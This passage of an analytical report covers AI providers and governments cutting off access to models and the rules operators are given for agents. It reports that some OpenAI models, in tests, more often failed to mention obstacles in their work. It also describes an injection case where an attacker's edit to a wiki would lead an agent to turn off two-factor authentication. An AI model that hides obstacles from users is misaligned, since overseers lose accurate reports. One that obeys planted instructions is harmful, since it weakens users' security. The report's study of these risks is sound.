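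Windsurf bought as much Claude capacity as it could from other hosts, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let customers enter their own Anthropic keys. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf instead and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped offering its services to companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported countries, including China, wherever those companies operate. The rule took effect immediately. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the authorities, and that they could use Claude to help build competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

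In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers who were using its models in China without official access, giving them about two weeks' notice that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and other Chinese companies quickly offered free credits and help with switching to their services. Microsoft said eligible Chinese customers could still use the same models through Azure OpenAI.

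### Companies caught between governments

Sanctions can make a provider withdraw a service even if it has no dispute with the customer. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that Khan had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. It acknowledged being in contact with the court during the process that ended in the sanctioned official's "disconnection", but its account leaves unclear who made the final decision.

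In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts four days later. EU sanctions don't bind Indian companies, and Nayara said it had paid for its licenses in full. It took Microsoft to court in Delhi and moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff. Microsoft restored the service about eight days after suspending it. The suspension didn't involve an AI model, but an AI agent that read email and calendars through those accounts would have lost access to both.

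### Starlink in Ukraine

Even basic facts about a withdrawal can be hard to establish, as the disputes over Starlink show. In 2023, the biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Elon Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea in September 2022, as Ukrainian drone boats approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that SpaceX had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. In both accounts, the boats lost their connection and washed ashore.

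Reuters reported another case in July 2025. Its sources said Musk ordered a Starlink shutdown in late September 2022 in areas that included parts of Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least 100 terminals lost their connection, and units lost contact with their surveillance drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with it.

In both accounts, coverage depended on location. Designers can program a drone to store a route home before it reaches the edge of reliable coverage, but a crew can't plan for an edge that moves without notice.

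### Retirement with notice

Providers also routinely withdraw models because they have newer ones. In a typical case, GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents* lists the removal of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a small Microsoft model, from Copilot on 18 December 2026 and suggests an alternative. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. One of its retirement dates happened to fall three days after the June order. Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026) warned readers that calls to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 would start to fail on 15 June.

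As in the example of the port, each day of notice saves a day of losses, because the customer can prepare while the old service still works. Suppose a company would lose €20,000 a day without a model, needs ten days to test a replacement, and would pay €50,000 to switch. The total cost is €250,000 with no notice, €150,000 with five days, which is slightly more than Windsurf had, and €50,000 with the two weeks that OpenAI gave Chinese developers. This company gains nothing from more than ten days' notice, but a hospital that must validate new software for months would need much more.

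When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. After strong complaints from users, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

### The cases compared

| Case | Decided by | Aimed at | Notice to users | Restored | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government | Foreign nationals, but hit everyone | None | After 18 days | Older Claude models |
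| Pentagon label, 2026 | US government, as a customer | One provider | Days | Still in court in July | Other customers, for Anthropic |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic | One customer | Under 5 days | After about 6 weeks | Other hosts and models |
| Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Anthropic | Customers with certain owners | None | No | Chinese models |
| China, 2024 | OpenAI | Users in unsupported regions | About 2 weeks | No | Chinese models, or Microsoft |
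| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions, with Microsoft's role disputed | One person | Not public | No report of it | Swiss email provider |
| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | One company | None | After about 8 days | Indian email provider |
| Starlink, 2022 | SpaceX, with facts disputed | An area | None | Unclear | Few |
| Model retirements | Provider | All users of a model | Usually weeks or months | Rarely | Newer model |

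Security orders and sanctions came with the least warning, probably because notice would give the target time to get around the measure. Notice of commercial decisions varied more. The table covers only a few cases, all chosen because they are well known, so it can't show how much notice is typical.

The fallbacks also protect against different things. Opus 4.8 was a good fallback for Fable 5 because the order named only two models, and Opus 4.8 was not one of them. It would not have helped Windsurf or a Chinese-owned company, because they lost Anthropic as a supplier. A second American provider might have helped them, but someone under US sanctions needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction or software on their own computers. A customer should therefore check whether a fallback would still work if they lost access to one model, one company's models, or all suppliers in one country.

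### Did pressure change anyone's conduct?

According to the theory of leverage, a target should give in to a credible threat if a cut-off would hurt it more than giving in. The June order only partly fits this theory. The 90-minute ultimatum failed, but the cut-off then led to a new filter and a list of commitments. Anthropic may have judged that the government was bluffing or had misunderstood the jailbreak, and it had little time to find out. Some of the commitments continued work the company was already doing with the government, so its conduct may have changed less than the list suggests.

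The order seems to have had a clearer effect on a company it didn't name. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration, while objecting that this shouldn't become normal. Carrying out a threat against one target can therefore benefit a government by influencing others, even when the government loses more than it gains from the target's own concessions.

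The Pentagon's pressure didn't work in the same way. Anthropic went to court instead of dropping its restrictions. A few hundred million dollars was a small sum for a company that could raise $65 billion from investors a few months later. The International Criminal Court also resisted pressure, keeping its arrest warrants in place through 2025 despite the sanctions.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that, during talks over Ukrainian minerals, American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink. Musk denied this. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement on 30 April, but the United States had also suspended military aid and intelligence sharing in March, so nobody can isolate the effect of any threat over Starlink.

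A cut-off can be meant solely to deny a service to a rival, and several of these cut-offs weren't attempts to gain leverage. Anthropic asked Windsurf for nothing, and neither AI company offered Chinese customers a way to regain access other than changing where they were based or who owned them.

Users left mainly when they had an alternative. Chinese companies recruited OpenAI's former users within days, and the court decided in late 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package. Ukraine stayed with Starlink because in April 2025 it had about 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than 1,000 from Eutelsat, the main European alternative. GitHub now sells access to Claude Fable 5.2 alongside models from Google and Microsoft, so the June order didn't make it leave. But GitHub is one large reseller, and its choice is weak evidence about smaller or foreign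 customers, who may have bought backups without announcing it.

### China's draft controls

Governments outside the United States may soon have similar powers. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already released as open source. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

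The draft is almost the reverse of the June order, which treated online access as an export. A foreign company that calls a Chinese model over the internet could keep doing so, but one that wanted to run a restricted model on servers in its own country might need permission. Whatever China intends, such a rule would steer foreign customers toward the kind of access that is easiest to withdraw later. China would still be unable to withdraw weights they had already downloaded.

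### Threats that nobody hears about

Known cut-offs are a poor sample of how governments and companies use this kind of power, because the most effective threats leave little to report. One case became public because of the June dispute and might otherwise have stayed unknown. Some weeks before the dispute, the US government had asked Anthropic to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so. Press accounts identified the telecommunications company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which denied any links to China.

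The public record can understate how often threats to withdraw access work. Suppose governments make 100 threats. In 80 cases the target gives in quietly, and journalists find out about eight of them. The other 20 targets refuse, and all 20 cut-offs are reported. Someone who counted the 28 known cases would conclude that threats work 29% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. The record can also be biased the other way, because a target that ignores an empty threat may keep quiet about it.

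Small customers are missing from the case reports because newspapers don't cover it when a provider closes a two-person company's account. Such closures may well be the most common kind of deliberate withdrawal. Providers could publish how many accounts they close, how much notice they give, how many closures they reverse and how many began with a government request.

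## Written rules and surveys: what operators are told and what they have prepared

When a provider withdraws a service without notice, its customers can rely only on what they have already prepared. AI developers, cloud companies and governments have published rules or advice on what to prepare. Outsiders can use these texts as a standard, but they need a test, an inspection or a sound survey to find out whether anyone follows them.

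### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI published the current version of the Model Spec, its rules for models, on 29 October 2026 and described the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty among the new version's five basic values, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which the model should make errors and risks visible and not evade correction or shutdown.

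An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains detailed procedures for agents. These are probably still a fair guide, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Under the 2025 procedures, an agent works within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers its goals, the costs it may incur and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a scope with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. If the agent can't complete the task within its scope, it must notify the user and ask them to approve a wider one, even if it judges that going ahead would benefit the user. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops.

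If the travel program's scope allows only one payment service and that service times out, the program may not switch to another on its own. If the user is asleep, the hold on the seat expires. The user can avoid this by approving a fallback service in advance. But each approved fallback gives the program another way to spend money if it is manipulated, so the user should set a spending limit that covers all of them.

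Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) relies more on judgment because fixed rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It favors rules when mistakes would be severe, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A large payment to an account number supplied by an unfamiliar tool server seems to meet all three conditions, so Anthropic's reasoning supports a firm rule here, such as always getting confirmation from the user.

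| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions inside a tool's output | No authority by default | Information, not commands |
| Trust in the tool itself | Assess both the tool and the party behind it | Trust an established tool unless it is clearly faulty |
| When to ask the user | When the task would exceed the agreed scope, or a costly step rests on doubtful instructions | When there is real ambiguity, but not more than a simple task needs |
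| Work the agent can't finish | State what it can't do, then carry out the rest if possible | Tell the user instead of faking success |

Both companies tell their models not to obey whatever a tool returns. Without exceptions, this rule would block useful behavior, because an error message such as "Retry after 60 seconds" is also an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 change that lets models give some tool outputs implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. A request to wait 60 seconds would presumably qualify. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells an agent to follow a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added turning off two-factor authentication to the wiki's security instructions. The agent should check with the user before turning it off.

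These rules help less with silent failures. Anthropic wants Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is "clear evidence" of a fault. A currency tool that returns last month's exchange rate provides no such evidence. The rule works only if the agent notices the problem, and in experiments agents often failed to notice.

Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a weak duty to volunteer information from a stronger duty not to deceive, including through selective emphasis or misleading implications. An AI agent that left a failed payment out of an itinerary would break the stronger duty. If the agent briefly switched to a second search tool and got the same fares, only the weak duty would apply to mentioning the switch. A company that wants to know about every switch should have its software record them.

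Anthropic also wants Claude to stop when a request to do so genuinely comes from the company, partly because it considers doing nothing rarely harmful. This holds for most writing and programming, but a program that stops halfway through a bank transfer can do harm. OpenAI's 2025 text addresses this case more directly. It says that before an irreversible step, an agent should prepare for a sudden shutdown, for example by backing up its data, doing a trial run, and recording what it has done and how to reverse it. A person or a backup model could then use that record to complete the transfer without repeating the half already done.

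OpenAI states that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own models. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Yet in two of the company's tests that November, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles than their predecessor did.

OpenAI has also built tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, introduced in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Such tests are much better evidence of how a model behaves than the text alone, provided they include hard cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October version of the Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers. A model could handle the altered wiki correctly and still mishandle an ambiguous timeout.

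### Advice from a cloud company

The software around a model can enforce limits that the model might fail to follow. AWS, a vendor, publishes voluntary guidance on how to build such software.

Besides the fallback chains and automatic cutoffs described earlier, AWS advises developers to set timeouts and retries separately for each tool and to store the order of fallbacks in a central registry, not in each agent's code. If a backup service closes, a company with 40 agents then has only one list to correct. But a mistake in that list would affect all 40 agents at once, so the company should test changes on a few first.

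AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* covers three kinds of failure. In the simplest, a component fails, as when a tool times out. In the second, agents fail to coordinate, for example because each is waiting for the other. In the third, every service responds normally but the business around it has changed. A supplier may have altered the format of its invoices, or a manager may be late approving a purchase. AWS considers the third kind the one companies most often forget to test.

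AWS recommends running these tests automatically, blocking any new version of an agent that handles failures worse than the old one, and turning every real incident into a new test. AWS rates the risk of having no failure tests as high and the risk of having no fallbacks as medium, which fits Gabrielson's warning about fallbacks that nobody exercises.

Blocking bad versions takes more trials than a developer might expect, because agents' results vary by chance. If an agent passes 60 of 100 failure tests and its new version passes 55, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. For a 5-point drop to be twice its standard error, each version needs about 780 trials.

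The advice also promotes AWS's own products for monitoring agents, evaluating them and injecting faults. These may work well, but a company that runs its agents, fallbacks and alarms on AWS could lose all of them in one outage. AWS provides no figures on how many customers follow the guidance or how much downtime it prevents.

### Safe stops in law and standards

Some rules for automated vehicles are legally binding, but they leave a lot of room to decide what counts as a safe stop. In its standard J3016, the engineering association SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A note to the definition allows a vehicle to stop in its current lane as well as to move out of traffic. Some of the robotaxis that blocked roads in Wuhan might therefore have met the definition, which strengthens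 Smith's case for a stricter minimum.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a driverless car to have a sufficiently stable and protected radio connection to its technical supervisor, the person responsible for overseeing it. If the connection breaks or an intruder gains access to it, the car must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which the law defines as the state that gives other people the greatest possible safety, with due regard to the traffic.

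That rule is sensible for one car with a broken radio, but in a citywide network outage it would make every driverless car in the city stop at about the same time. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring companies to show where a whole fleet would stop and how long clearing the roads would take without a network.

California has concentrated on helping emergency services deal with robotaxis. Under a state law, AB 1777, whose main duties began in July 2026, companies must maintain an emergency phone line and give each car a two-way voice link to a remote operator. If officials send a message closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. These duties address several problems from the San Francisco blackout, but companies still need enough staff and a working network to meet them.

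### Financial rules

The most developed laws on dependence come from finance. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers technology services in general, so it also applies when a bank rents an AI model.

Suppose a bank wants to process payments with an agent that runs on a hosted American model. Because payments are a critical function, DORA requires the bank to first consider how easily it could replace the provider and whether it already relies on the same company, or a closely connected one, for other work. The bank must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. DORA does not limit how much a bank may buy from one supplier, so the bank can complete these steps and still depend on a single company.

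The bank must also test its continuity plans, including a switch to backup systems, at least once a year. It needs a documented exit plan that it has "sufficiently tested", a phrase that could allow a tabletop exercise instead of a real switch. Its contract must require the provider to keep the service running during a transition period. That clause couldn't have overridden the June 2026 order, so a tested exit plan would have been far more useful.

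A backup model that is technically ready may still need approval. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check data restrictions, promises to customers and validation procedures before moving work to another model. If that review takes two weeks, the backup is unavailable for that long, even if the software could activate it in a minute. The bank can avoid the delay by reviewing the backup model in advance. The law firm also recommends recording when access ended and which model the company switched to.

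DORA lets EU authorities supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. In November 2025, they published their first list of 19 critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities update the list every year, and their criteria include how many important financial companies rely on a supplier and how hard that supplier is to replace. Model providers could therefore join the list as banks hand more work to agents.

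Supervisors can inspect a critical provider, recommend changes and fine it for withholding information. If the provider ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial companies to suspend or stop using the service. Because this sanction is itself a cut-off, regulators may hesitate to use it against a provider that banks can't replace, which gives that provider some leverage over its supervisors.

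The United Kingdom has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise their services to the financial sector. Under the rules, only designated companies have to test how they would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and plan for an orderly end to a service. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any suppliers. The committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

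DORA requires each financial company to keep a register of its technology suppliers, and an early trial suggests that even this basic duty can be hard. EU authorities tested 947 trial registers in 2024, before the law applied, and 6.5% passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the others failed fewer than five checks, so many of the mistakes were probably small, and companies have had time to improve. Still, a bank with an inaccurate register may not realize that its main supplier and its backup rent from the same cloud provider.

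### What companies report about themselves

The well-known surveys mostly don't measure how many companies outside these regimes have prepared. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms in 2024. About a third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. This is better evidence than most industry surveys because the regulators had no product to sell. But the survey predates most of today's agents, and a firm that names a common supplier may or may not have a working backup.

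A 2025 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI companies, asked more directly about models. Of the 100 chief information officers surveyed, 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Even with a random sample, the margin of error on the newer figure would be nearly 10 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance.

Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders the same year. Only 11% had switched model providers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Both firms profit if businesses buy more AI, which is a reason for some caution about their figures, though the low rate of switching doesn't obviously help them.

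A company that uses several models may still have no fallback. It might use one for programming, another for customer service and a third for images, with none able to do another's work. If all three come from the same provider, the company loses them all when its account is closed. The low rate of switching is also ambiguous, since companies may stay with a provider because they are satisfied or because they can't leave.

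A more useful survey would ask about a specific event, for example, "When did you last disconnect your main model provider during live work, and how long did the backup take to finish the task?" A company can't answer that by citing a plan it has never tried. The survey should also ask who controls the backup and whether it runs on the same cloud as the main provider, and it should include companies that have never run the test in its results.

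The response rate also matters, since prepared companies are probably more willing to reply. If 60% of respondents have tested a fallback, and companies that have tested one are three times as likely to respond as the rest, then the true share among all companies surveyed is 33%. A seller of backup services could make the bias worse by surveying its own customers, most of whom have already bought a backup.
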